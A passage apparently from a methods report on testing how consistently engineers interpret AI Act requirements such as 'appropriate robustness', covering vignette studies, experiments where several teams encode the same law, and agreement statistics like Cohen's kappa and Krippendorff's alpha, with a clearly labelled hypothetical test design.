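Some overestimation is reasonable. A reader who knows only their own interpretation, and who initially considers every split of opinion equally likely, should estimate that two-thirds of other people agree with them. The participants' estimates were close to this. The researchers had also chosen terms on which courts disagreed, so an estimate of two-thirds was bound to be too high for most participants.

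A larger study supports this interpretation. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, recruited 1,380 people online and tested 46 insurance scenarios, each in three versions. One policy covered damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the version the researchers considered clearly covered, the wind directly damaged a roof. In the one they considered clearly excluded, the policyholder was working on the roof in a strong wind and dropped a toolbox on it when his phone startled him. In the disputed version, the wind drove waves into the house.

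On the disputed versions, participants overestimated agreement by 15 percentage points on average. In some cases where most people agreed, participants slightly underestimated agreement. Across the cases, when the share of people giving an answer rose by ten points, the average estimate rose by only about two. People seem to guess moderately high agreement almost regardless of the case, which means they are bad at telling a contested reading from one that most people share.

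Drafters need to make that distinction when they decide which words to define. A drafter who is sure that "robustness" excludes deliberate attacks will see no need to say so. Warning drafters about the bias may not help much. In an earlier experiment described by Solan and colleagues, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement told participants about the bias, but it persisted.

Drafters can instead predict, beside each verdict in the answer key, how many of 100 engineers will give the same answer, and researchers can check those predictions. A case where the drafters predict 90 and only 20 engineers agree deserves attention before one where the drafters already expected disagreement. Solan and colleagues advise judges to treat disagreement among courts as evidence that a text is unclear, even when each judge finds it clear. A drafting committee could treat an unexpected reading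 from a single engineer the same way. Neither insurance study tested engineers, so the size of the effect on a technical requirement is unknown.

### Two studies of the AI Act

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) used short cases to test whether a chart of 20 questions helps people, particularly those without legal training, sort AI systems into the risk classes of the AI Act's 2021 draft. The study concerned risk classification rather than robustness.

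The researchers recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without. Each person classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the draft, and then four others using the decision tree. The researchers rotated the cases so that each of the eight received equal numbers of verdicts with and without the tree. They called four of the cases obvious because the draft dealt with them, and took the other four from publications that described them as difficult.

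The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, where it rose from 65.6% without the tree to 71.9% with it. Each condition had 32 answers, so the number correct rose from 21 to 23, with one more from the lawyers and one more from everyone else. Such a small gain could easily be luck. It might also be due to practice, since everyone used the tree second.

Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With the tree, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the difficult ones. Among people without legal training, it fell to −0.03 on the difficult cases, slightly worse than chance.

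The tree's first question may be partly responsible. It asks whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", and several participants said they didn't know when harm became significant. Because the question is yes-or-no, two people who interpret that phrase differently can end up on separate branches. Participants who used the tree disagreed even about a supposedly obvious case, a system that recognises patients' emotions. Nearly half thought it would not significantly breach anyone's rights and called it limited-risk, while the researchers' answer key classed it as high-risk.

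The tree saved time for people unfamiliar with the draft Act, but those who knew the Act took longer with the tree. The whole group averaged 103 seconds per case with the tree and 96 without it.

The researchers based the study's answer key on their own reading of the draft, with help from two legal experts, so the accuracy figures measure how often participants matched that reading. Legislators have since changed the risk classes.

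Schnitzer and colleagues used the final Act and studied where people got stuck. In the first phase, 11 employees of the industrial company each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. In the second, 67 others used the tool alone, and the software logged what they did.

Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws cover the system and require an outside body to assess it. That question refers to 20 laws, and few engineers know their scope in enough detail to answer it.

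In the observed sessions, several participants considering the Act's list of prohibited practices judged how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was intended to do. People might not have reported this problem themselves. For example, an employee with a video system for detecting fights on trains might start thinking about what a hostile government could do with the cameras. The researchers blamed the wording of the prohibitions, which focuses on actions and their consequences, while other parts of the Act describe types of system.

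The study did not score answers against a key. The researchers concluded that thinking about misuse often led to misclassification, but they published no error rate. Participants brought their own systems, so there was no common set of cases on which to measure agreement. The 46 users who reported no difficulty may have understood every question or misread some without noticing. The researchers describe one way this could happen. The AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knows the Machinery Regulation's definition could apply it to the AI Act without realising the mistake.

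Interviews have a similar limitation. *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven AI practitioners, who said they had difficulty interpreting the Act. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight experts about the Act's demands for explainable systems, and several complained that it doesn't define what counts as transparent. These interviews help identify passages that seem unclear, but two people who both call a passage unclear might still give the same verdict on every real product.

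Medicine provides a better model for testing a text before it takes effect. As the World Health Organization prepared the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, researchers tested the proposed guidelines for eating disorders against the existing ones by giving clinicians vignettes that experts had developed from real cases and validated. According to *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11*, the proposed guidelines were a significant improvement. The drafters of an AI requirement could compare old and new wordings in the same way.

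### How vignette studies go wrong

The wording of a vignette can reveal the expected answer. One of Hanif and colleagues' cases described a system that identifies political protesters and "creates a significant chilling effect" on their freedom of assembly. The tree's first question is about significant harm to fundamental rights, so the description had already answered it. Participants disagreed about five of the eight cases, but not this one. Vignette 3 in the X-ray set mentions a tester who darkened some images. It omits the words "attack" and "security" because either would point readers towards the cybersecurity paragraph.

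The question can be leading too. In Waldon and colleagues' study, 89% of people said yes to claims the researchers thought were clearly covered, but only 72% said no to claims the researchers thought were clearly not covered. Participants may have been reluctant to refuse a policyholder, or may have preferred saying yes. A robustness study can ask half the engineers whether the software meets the requirement and the other half whether it falls short.

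Engineers may also use the verdict to express their opinion of the product overall. Someone who believes that manipulation falls under cybersecurity might still hesitate to tick "yes" for software that misses 30 patients in 100. Asking separately whether the product is acceptable overall lets them express that opinion there. But experiments on everyday rules found that adding a question about blame makes people rely more on a rule's wording when they decide whether someone broke it. The drafters therefore need to answer the same questions as the engineers.

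The mix of cases also affects the result. If readers all agree on ten vignettes and split evenly on two, average agreement will be about 92%, even though they disagree about what the requirement means in the only two cases where they needed it. A study made up entirely of disputed cases would make an ordinary requirement seem far less clear than it is. Researchers should report results for clear and borderline cases separately.

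They also shouldn't trust their own sense of which cases are clear. Waldon and colleagues classed their scenarios as "covered", "excluded" or "disputed" before collecting data, but in a few sets participants gave much the same verdicts on all three versions. The researchers acknowledged that they had probably shown some false consensus bias. They had also dropped 34 people who gave unexpected answers to both of their clear cases, assuming these people weren't paying attention. In a study of engineers, that rule could remove the very people who misread the requirement. A factual question, such as how many cases the software detected at the second hospital, would be a better attention check.

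Even a careful answer may not predict what an engineer does at work. *Surveys in clinical research*, a methods guide for doctors, warns that vignettes may be less robust than encounters with real patients because they summarise the information and describe a fixed situation. The engineer also risks nothing by answering "no" to a vignette, whereas the same answer at work could delay a release and start an argument with a manager. A survey may therefore make engineers look stricter than they are.

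Using real incidents makes the vignettes more realistic, but they still give engineers facts they would normally have to discover. In Vignette 1, engineers read that the software performs badly on darker images. An engineer who correctly fails the software after reading this might never have thought to test it on darker images.

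## Giving several teams the same rule to build

Engineers who build a system have to make decisions that answering a vignette doesn't require, such as which images to test, how often to take a reading and what to do when two conditions apply at once. Many of these decisions don't feel like interpretation, so researchers may not think to ask about them in a survey.

Researchers can give one requirement to several teams that work separately, then run the finished systems on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the teams may have read the requirement differently, or one of them may have made a programming mistake. To tell these apart, each team can write down beforehand what its system should do in a few simple cases. A system that departs from its own team's prediction has a bug. If two systems behave as their teams predicted and their outputs still differ, the teams have read the requirement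 differently.

Programming a rule and running it can also expose gaps that careful reading misses. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, programmed three possible readings of Italy's electoral law and ran them on the votes from the 2022 general election. The law distributes leftover seats among constituencies but excludes any party that has already reached its national total. It doesn't specify the order of the steps, and the order affects which parties have reached their total when each constituency is handled. One reading handles the constituencies one after another, and reversing their order replaced six deputies. The wording is plain, so readers questioned about each clause separately might have agreed on all of them. But Coppola coded all three readings alone, so the study shows how much the choice of reading matters and not how often programmers would choose differently.

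### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce a speed limit, a rule that seems to need no interpretation. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a second file with the speed limits.

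The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. According to Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023), the "letter" group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive and the "intent" group issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the speed limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

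A short example shows how the counts can differ so much. Suppose the limit is 55 mph and the car's readings are 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 56 and 54. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues four tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as a single offence issues two, and one that allows a tolerance of 5 mph issues none. If the car recorded its speed once a second, 498 tickets would represent about eight minutes above the limit.

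The difference between 498 and 1 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, because the researchers told the two groups to read the law differently. The spread among programmers given identical instructions would be better evidence, but a single figure for each group doesn't show it. The accounts by Beyer and Ars Technica also give no ticket count for the group with the written specification, the result a drafter would most want to see.

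The experiment shows that a rule with a number in it can leave more open to interpretation than its drafters might expect. The speed limit set how fast people could drive but did not define what counts as one offence, because a police officer with a speed gun never had to decide that. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) notes that the commuting route had at most two police cars on a given day and often none. Whoever set the limit probably did not expect hundreds of tickets for one trip, although nobody recorded the drafters' view.

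Almost all the students said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one who would, provided she could build in an exception for herself. In a survey about reasonable enforcement, the students would probably have favored much more lenient enforcement than they programmed.

### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy law

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a short passage of American bankruptcy law to turn into software. The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, family support such as child maintenance, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Each team built a web tool that asked a debtor questions and then predicted whether the passage applied. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired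 a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

Courts agree that each kind of debt needs its own decision, since one person may have all three. The researchers tested the tools on invented debtors with different combinations of debts, and 13 of the 15 tools gave wrong or incomplete advice (eight of the nine built by computer scientists alone and five of the six built by mixed teams). Some errors were too lenient, such as several teams' belief that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school. Others were too strict, as when tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so that person might never learn about possible relief from a student loan.

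Several of the law students had explained the passage correctly to their partners, so the errors in their teams' tools arose later. The students typically wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, and the programmer treated it as the specification. Some outlines gave no instruction for a person with two kinds of debt, and one flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. If researchers had only surveyed these law students, they might have concluded that most of the mixed teams understood the law and would build it correctly.

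"Undue hardship" produced a more consistent error. Most American courts ask, among other things, whether repayment would leave the debtor without a "minimal" standard of living. Five of the six mixed teams made the test stricter than courts do, and the sixth told users to see a lawyer. Many of the law students believed that software needed sharp categories, so they replaced the minimal standard with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it.

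None of the teams without a law student recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Three of these teams came across the courts' main test while searching online but left it out.

An engineer who has to turn "appropriate robustness" into a threshold faces a similar temptation to use whatever number is easiest to compute. It is hard to predict whether that would make the requirement stricter or looser. The poverty line was harsher than the courts' test, but a standard benchmark could easily be more lenient than the drafters wanted.

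Escher and colleagues measured confidence by asking participants how they would let others use their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students would have put their tools on a legal advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists would also have let court clerks record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the law students would. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners would not have allowed this either. One of them belonged to the only mixed team whose tool handled the three kinds of debt correctly.

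### Comparing the code itself

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to convert parts of Australia's Copyright Act into if-then rules that a computer can run. The assistants worked alone in the first week. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting where they agreed on definitions of key terms, then coded different sections of the Act separately.

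For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of items the two had in common by the average number the two had written. If one coder defined 40 terms, another defined 60 and 10 were identical, their similarity would be 10 divided by 50, or 20%. The researchers then tidied the code, for instance by removing words like "the" and putting verbs in the present tense, and recalculated the scores.

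| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

According to the paper's introduction, the similarity of the rules rose from 4.27% to 57.64%, but the paper's tables show that these figures are for terms. Part of the rise was nearly automatic, because the coders had just written a shared list of terms. The rules, which carry the legal content, remained much less alike.

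The coders may have agreed about the law even where their rules scored low. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two versions always give the same result, but the method counts them as different. In the first week, one coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones. Running all three sets of rules on the same invented cases, such as a student photocopying a chapter, would have shown which differences were only in style and which came from reading the law differently.

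Witt and colleagues also say they cannot determine definitively whether the code matches the Act, because Australian courts have the final word on the Act's meaning. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) likewise calls every encoding an interpretation and warns that some jurisdictions will have no true gold standard. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), earlier projects checked their code against a government's own program, a calculator, the encodings themselves or a single official outcome. None of these is a record of what the drafters meant.

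### A proposed test for "appropriate robustness"

No one appears to have published this kind of experiment on an AI safety requirement. The design below is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

Five teams receive Article 15, the recitals, any official guidelines and a description of one fixed version of the tuberculosis software. Each team writes a plan for testing whether the software achieves "an appropriate level of robustness". The plan lists the tests, including any deliberate attacks, and sets a pass mark. Teams also note every decision they think the text left to them. They submit their plans before seeing any results, because a team that knew the software detected 70% of cases on darker images might choose a pass mark to fit that result.

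The researchers then run every test in any of the plans. Suppose the software detects 91 of every 100 cases on images from other machines, 88 on blurred images, 70 on darker images and 40 on images that an attacker has altered. The software passes a plan only if it reaches the pass mark on every test in that plan.

| Team | Tests | Pass mark | Lowest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Other machines | 90 | 91 | Pass |
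| B | Other machines, darker | 85 | 70 | Fail |
| C | Other machines, blurred | 85 | 88 | Pass |
| D | Other machines, attacks | 85 | 40 | Fail |
| E | Other machines, darker, blurred | 65 | 70 | Pass |

Three teams pass the software and two fail it. To find out why, the researchers can swap the teams' pass marks. Teams B and E have the same lowest result, so they would reach the same verdict if they used the same pass mark. Teams A and D would still disagree whichever pass mark in the table they shared, because they dispute whether attacks belong in a robustness test. A clearer number in the requirement could therefore settle the disagreement between B and E, but not the one between A and D.

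Teams A and C both pass the software, but their plans are not equivalent. If an update lowered detection on other machines from 91 to 87, Team A would fail the software and Team C would still pass it. Researchers should therefore run the plans on several versions of the software, some better and some worse, because different readings of the rule can give the same result on a single version.

Comparing which tests the plans cover takes care, as the copyright study showed. One team may write "exposure shift" and another "darker images" for the same test. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote which plan should match the tests by what they do to an image. The strength of each test also matters, because two teams can both include blurred images but mean very different amounts of blur.

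Checking the teams' tests against the drafters' intent again requires an answer key. Before the teams start, each drafter separately marks a long list of possible tests as required, outside the requirement or left to the developer, and states which results should fail. If a team invents a test that isn't on the list, the drafters judge it without learning who proposed it. Drafters who agree with Nolte and colleagues that attacks belong under cybersecurity would say that Team D had failed the software for the wrong reason. If the drafters had deliberately left the pass mark open, the difference between Teams B and E would fall within the freedom they meant to give.

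### Cost, small samples and students

Building software takes far longer than answering questions. Escher and colleagues paid their 25 participants $20 an hour, up to $100 each, for a total of at most $2,500, and had more than 100 hours of recordings to analyse. Professional engineers would cost much more. Five teams of two, working a 40-hour week at an assumed $100 an hour per person, would cost $40,000, not including testing. Asking teams to write test plans without building the software costs less.

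At that price most studies will have few teams, which limits what they can show. Suppose one in five of all engineering teams would include attacks in a robustness test. A study with five teams would have no such team about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). Unanimous results are also weak evidence, because five randomly chosen teams would all pass the software about 5% of the time even if 45% of all teams would fail it. A small study can prove that some competent people read a sentence a certain way, which may be enough to make a drafter reconsider it, but it can't estimate how common that reading is. The bankruptcy study is also too small to show whether adding a law student helps, since one of six tools was correct in one group and one of nine in the other.

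A sensible compromise is to run the building study first and use its results to write vignettes for a larger survey. For example, if one team includes attacks in its plan, researchers know to ask a hundred engineers about attacks.

Another reason for caution is that the bankruptcy teams were mostly students, and none worked for more than four and a half hours. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long timelines. Professionals would have more time and probably a compliance department, which should reduce careless mistakes like the one about fraudsters enrolling in school, but may do less to prevent a misreading shared by a whole profession. Unlike student volunteers, companies also have a reason to choose easy tests for their own products.

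The programmers in all three experiments worked before AI coding tools became common. Teams that now rely on the same AI model could produce nearly identical plans, so researchers should record which tools each team used.

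## Calculating agreement and match with intent

Vignette studies and building experiments both produce a grid, with a row for each engineer, a column for each case and a verdict in most of the cells. Researchers measure agreement by comparing the rows with one another, and match with intent by comparing each row with the drafters' answer key.

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, devised one of the statistics below. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he calls agreement "replicability" and a match with a trusted standard "accuracy". He considers accuracy the stronger evidence but recommends measuring replicability, because trusted standards are rarely available. An answer key recorded in advance would be such a standard.

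### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose engineers A and B each judge whether 100 systems comply with a requirement.

| | B: compliant | B: non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compliant | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A: non-compliant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two readers give the same verdict, here (80 + 5) / 100 = 85%. With more than two readers, it is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same case that match. It is easy to explain and useful for a first look, but two engineers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has read the cases.

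Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Reader A passes 90% of the systems and Reader B passes 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a system 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85) and both would fail it 1.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.15), so expected agreement is 78%. With observed agreement of 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. Kappa suits studies in which the same two readers judge every case and choose between answers that have no order.

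Now suppose A and B both pass 45 systems and both fail 40, while A alone again passes 10 and B alone passes 5. They still agree on 85%. But A now passes 55 systems and B passes 50, so expected agreement is only 50% (0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50), and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Kappa differs because lopsided verdicts leave less room to do better than chance. When the engineers passed nearly everything, they could have beaten chance by at most 22 percentage points, and they beat it by 7. When their verdicts were balanced, they could have beaten it by at most 50 points, and they beat it by 35.

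The low kappa also reflects a real problem. In the lopsided example, A and B gave 25 non-compliant verdicts between them, and only 10 of those (five from each) were for systems that both failed. Their agreement on failures was therefore 40%, compared with 84% in the balanced example. Their agreement on passes, calculated the same way, was 91% in the lopsided example and 86% in the balanced one. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) also uses the lopsided counts, and traces the idea of reporting the two figures separately to Cicchetti and Feinstein. For a safety requirement, the 40% is probably the most useful number, because a non-compliant verdict stops a release.

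Some statisticians regard kappa's sensitivity to lopsided verdicts as a defect and have proposed replacements. One, PABAK, is twice the percentage agreement minus 1, which gives 0.70 in both examples. In the lopsided example, AC1 gives 0.81 and the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, gives 0.82. All three values look reassuring, even though the two engineers agreed on fewer than half of their failure verdicts. Researchers should publish the four counts with whichever statistic they choose, so that others can check what the statistic leaves out.

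### Weighted kappa for graded verdicts

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That is too crude if engineers grade systems as "falls short", "borderline" or "meets the requirement", because a difference of two grades is worse than a difference of one. Weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by a weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

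A common weight is the square of the distance, so a one-grade difference counts 1 and a two-grade difference counts 4.

Suppose two engineers each put 30 systems in the bottom grade, 40 in the middle and 30 at the top, and they give the same grade to 60 of the 100. Ordinary kappa is 0.39. Weighted kappa here gives a one-grade difference a weight of 1 and a two-grade difference a weight of 4. By chance the engineers would differ by one grade on 48% of systems and by two grades on 18%, so the weighted expected disagreement is 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.20. If all 40 actual disagreements are one grade apart, the weighted observed disagreement is 0.40 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40 / 1.20, or 0.67. If all 40 are between the top and bottom grades, the weighted observed disagreement is 1.60 and weighted kappa is −0.33, which is worse than chance.

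The choice of weights matters a great deal, and researchers should make it before they see the verdicts. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio) suggests that weighted measures may suit many tasks better than unweighted ones, but warns that they make the result even harder to interpret.

Weighted kappa would be a mistake for the three answers "yes", "no" and "left open", because an engineer who chooses "left open" is making a claim about the text, not rating the system as halfway between passing and failing.

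### Krippendorff's alpha for many readers and missing answers

Most studies have more than two readers, and some readers skip cases. Krippendorff's alpha copes with both:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Here is a small example, with dashes for missing answers.

| Engineer | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
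| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| D | Yes | No | – | – | – |

Case 5 drops out because its only verdict has nothing to be compared with. That leaves 13 verdicts, eight yes and five no.

For each verdict, the researcher finds the share of other verdicts on the same case that differ from it. In Case 2, each of the three yeses differs from one of the three others, and the one no differs from all three, which adds up to 2 (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ + 1). In Case 4, each verdict differs from the only other one, which adds another 2. The remaining cases add nothing, so observed disagreement is 4 / 13, or 0.308.

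The expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 13 differ, which is 2 × (8/13) × (5/12), or 0.513. Alpha is 1 − 0.308 / 0.513 = 0.40.

Alpha can also weight disagreements by size when answers are graded. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four readers sort 12 items into five categories and 7 of the 48 possible answers are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the categories are just names and 0.815 if they are ranks. The second figure is higher because in two of the three disputed items, the only dissenter was one rank away from everyone else.

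With two readers, alpha and kappa are usually close, but kappa can be higher for the same rate of agreement when one reader is stricter than the other. Suppose two engineers agree on 60 of 100 systems and each passes 45. Kappa is 0.19 and alpha is 0.20. If they still agree on 60, but one passes 60 systems and the other passes 30, alpha stays at 0.20 while kappa rises to 0.26, even though one engineer now passes twice as many systems as the other.

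This happens because kappa calculates chance agreement from each reader's own pass rate, while alpha pools everyone's verdicts. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a serious fault in kappa. Their objection is reasonable for a study of whether a requirement is clear, because an engineer shouldn't need to know which colleague will interpret the requirement.

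### Entropy for a single case

Kappa and alpha summarise a whole set of cases, but drafters who want to know which case caused trouble need a number for each one. Shannon entropy measures how evenly readers spread their answers on a case:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of readers who gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers they gave. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. If twelve readers split 6 to 6, entropy is 1 bit. If they split 11 to 1, it is about 0.41 bits (0.115 + 0.299). If they all agree, it is zero.

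On a yes-or-no question, entropy ranks cases in the same order as percentage agreement. It is more useful when readers can choose from three or more answers. If 12 readers split 6–6–0 or 6–3–3, the most common answer gets half the votes either way, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first split and 1.5 bits for the second, where the answers are more spread out. He et al. use entropy to measure how much a panel of interpreters disagrees about a rule.

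Entropy does not correct for chance, and its maximum depends on the number of possible answers (1 bit for two, 1.58 bits for three), so researchers should compare entropy only between questions with the same options. Like the other measures of agreement, it does not depend on which answer is right.

### Scoring readers against the answer key

Suppose the answer key has 50 settled cases, and the drafters judged 10 of the systems non-compliant. One engineer's verdicts look like this:

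| | Drafters: non-compliant | Drafters: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: non-compliant | 6 | 2 |
| Engineer: compliant | 4 | 38 |

The engineer matched the drafters on 44 of 50 cases, or 88%. An engineer who passed everything would score only 8 percentage points lower, at 80%. The table shows that the engineer missed 4 of the 10 violations (40%) and raised false alarms about 2 of the 40 compliant systems (5%).

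A second engineer might catch all 10 violations but wrongly fail 6 compliant systems, which also gives a score of 88%, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. If the requirement concerns software that looks for tuberculosis, a missed violation could leave patients undiagnosed, while a false alarm means extra testing for the company. Researchers should therefore report the two error rates separately and put the cases the drafters left open in a separate table.

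Agreement can be high while match with intent is low, even across a large set of cases. Suppose two engineers sort 100 incident reports by whether Article 15's robustness requirement covers them. The drafters said yes to 30 accidental failures and no to both 40 deliberate attacks, which they put under cybersecurity, and 30 unrelated complaints.

Both engineers say yes to 68 of the 100 reports and no to 28. They split on the other four, two each way, so they agree on 96% and kappa is 0.90. But if one engineer said yes to every accidental failure and every attack and no to every complaint, that engineer matches the drafters on only 60% of the reports, and the other can do no better. All 40 of the first engineer's errors are attacks marked yes where the drafters intended no, so the drafters would know which word to look at.

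### How uncertain the results are

Suppose 24 of 30 engineers, or 80%, say that a system complies. The researchers want to know what share of all similar engineers would say so. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.80, n is 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the share of engineers who would disagree with the majority could be anywhere from one in ten to more than one in three. If 96 of 120 engineers gave the same verdict, the interval would narrow to 72%–86%. Halving the width therefore takes about four times as many engineers.

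The formula assumes that the engineers answered independently. Thirty engineers from three teams who have already discussed the requirement provide less information than thirty who don't know each other. Krippendorff warns that recruiting close acquaintances, or letting readers settle doubtful cases by consensus, makes agreement deceptively high.

Alpha's confidence interval has no simple formula, so researchers usually estimate it by bootstrapping, which means recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the data. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also used the bootstrap to estimate the probability that the true alpha was below a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. Their method resamples pairs of ratings,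 but a researcher who mainly wants to know how the result would change with different cases can resample whole cases instead.

The number of cases matters as much as the number of readers. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page from a text-analysis program's manual, says that two readers who use four categories equally often need at least 81 codings to test for an alpha of at least 0.667 and 139 to test for 0.800, at the usual 5% significance level. Rare categories require more. When one verdict in eight is "non-compliant", as in the lopsided example, the same formula gives about 240 for the 0.800 test, which is more cases than most studies of an AI requirement will have.

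### Harsh readers and difficult cases

A low alpha can result from one unusually strict engineer or from one confusing case, and these need different remedies. Checking each row and column of the grid helps to identify the cause. In this example, four engineers score four systems from 1 (clearly non-compliant) to 5 (clearly compliant).

| Engineer | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
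| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

D scores more harshly than the others. Adding one point to each of D's scores removes all the disagreement about the first three systems, but the scores for System 4 would still run from 1 to 5. To fix the first problem, D and the others may only need to agree on how good a system has to be to earn a 5. For System 4, the drafters should look at what is unusual about the system.

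In a larger study, researchers can fit a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the reader, an adjustment for the case and a remainder. The reader adjustments measure how harsh each reader is, and readers interpret a case differently if its remainders are large. This works only if readers judge the same cases or receive them at random. If a manager sends the weakest systems to reader D, D will look harsher than they are.

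Harshness is common enough to affect published results. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found opposite biases in two of the six legal annotators whose ratings produced its overall alpha of 0.651. But "harsh" only means harsher than the other readers. If the answer key gives System 1 a 4, D is the only engineer who read the requirement as intended.

### When experts approve nearly everything

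Alpha can reveal little when readers see hardly any bad cases, as an evaluation of TERE4AI from November 2026 shows. TERE4AI is an open-source tool that reads a system's documentation and turns the AI Act into requirements tailored to that system. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, ran it on a tool that ranks job applicants' résumés and on one that segments medical images. Five AI ethics experts then rated 37 of the requirements from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and said whether each was specific to the system. The experts compared the requirements with the wording of the Act, so the study measured their opinion of the tailored requirements, not whether those requirements matched what the legislators meant.

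| Criterion | Requirements a majority rated high | Alpha | Pairs of experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 37 of 37 | −0.13 | 91% |
| Completeness | 37 of 37 | −0.12 | 93% |
| Clarity | 35 of 37 | 0.16 | 93% |
| Specific to the system | 36 of 37 | 0.15 | 92% |

The last column counts a pair as agreeing if both experts gave a high rating (4, 5 or "yes") or both gave a low one.

Neither the low alphas nor the high percentages are very informative. On correctness, the experts gave 111 fives, 64 fours and 9 lower scores, so about 95% of their scores were high. If two experts each gave high scores 95% of the time and their scores were unrelated, they would still agree on about 91% of requirements, the same rate as the real experts.

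Alpha fell below zero because the experts used the top of the scale differently. One gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two gave mostly 4s. If one expert gave ten requirements a 5 each and another gave them all a 4, alpha would be −0.90, even though both approved of everything. Counting 4 and 5 as the same "high" verdict would raise agreement to 100% but leave alpha undefined, because the formula would give 1 − 0/0. Alpha measures whether readers distinguish the same cases from one another, and the experts' scores showed few differences between these requirements.

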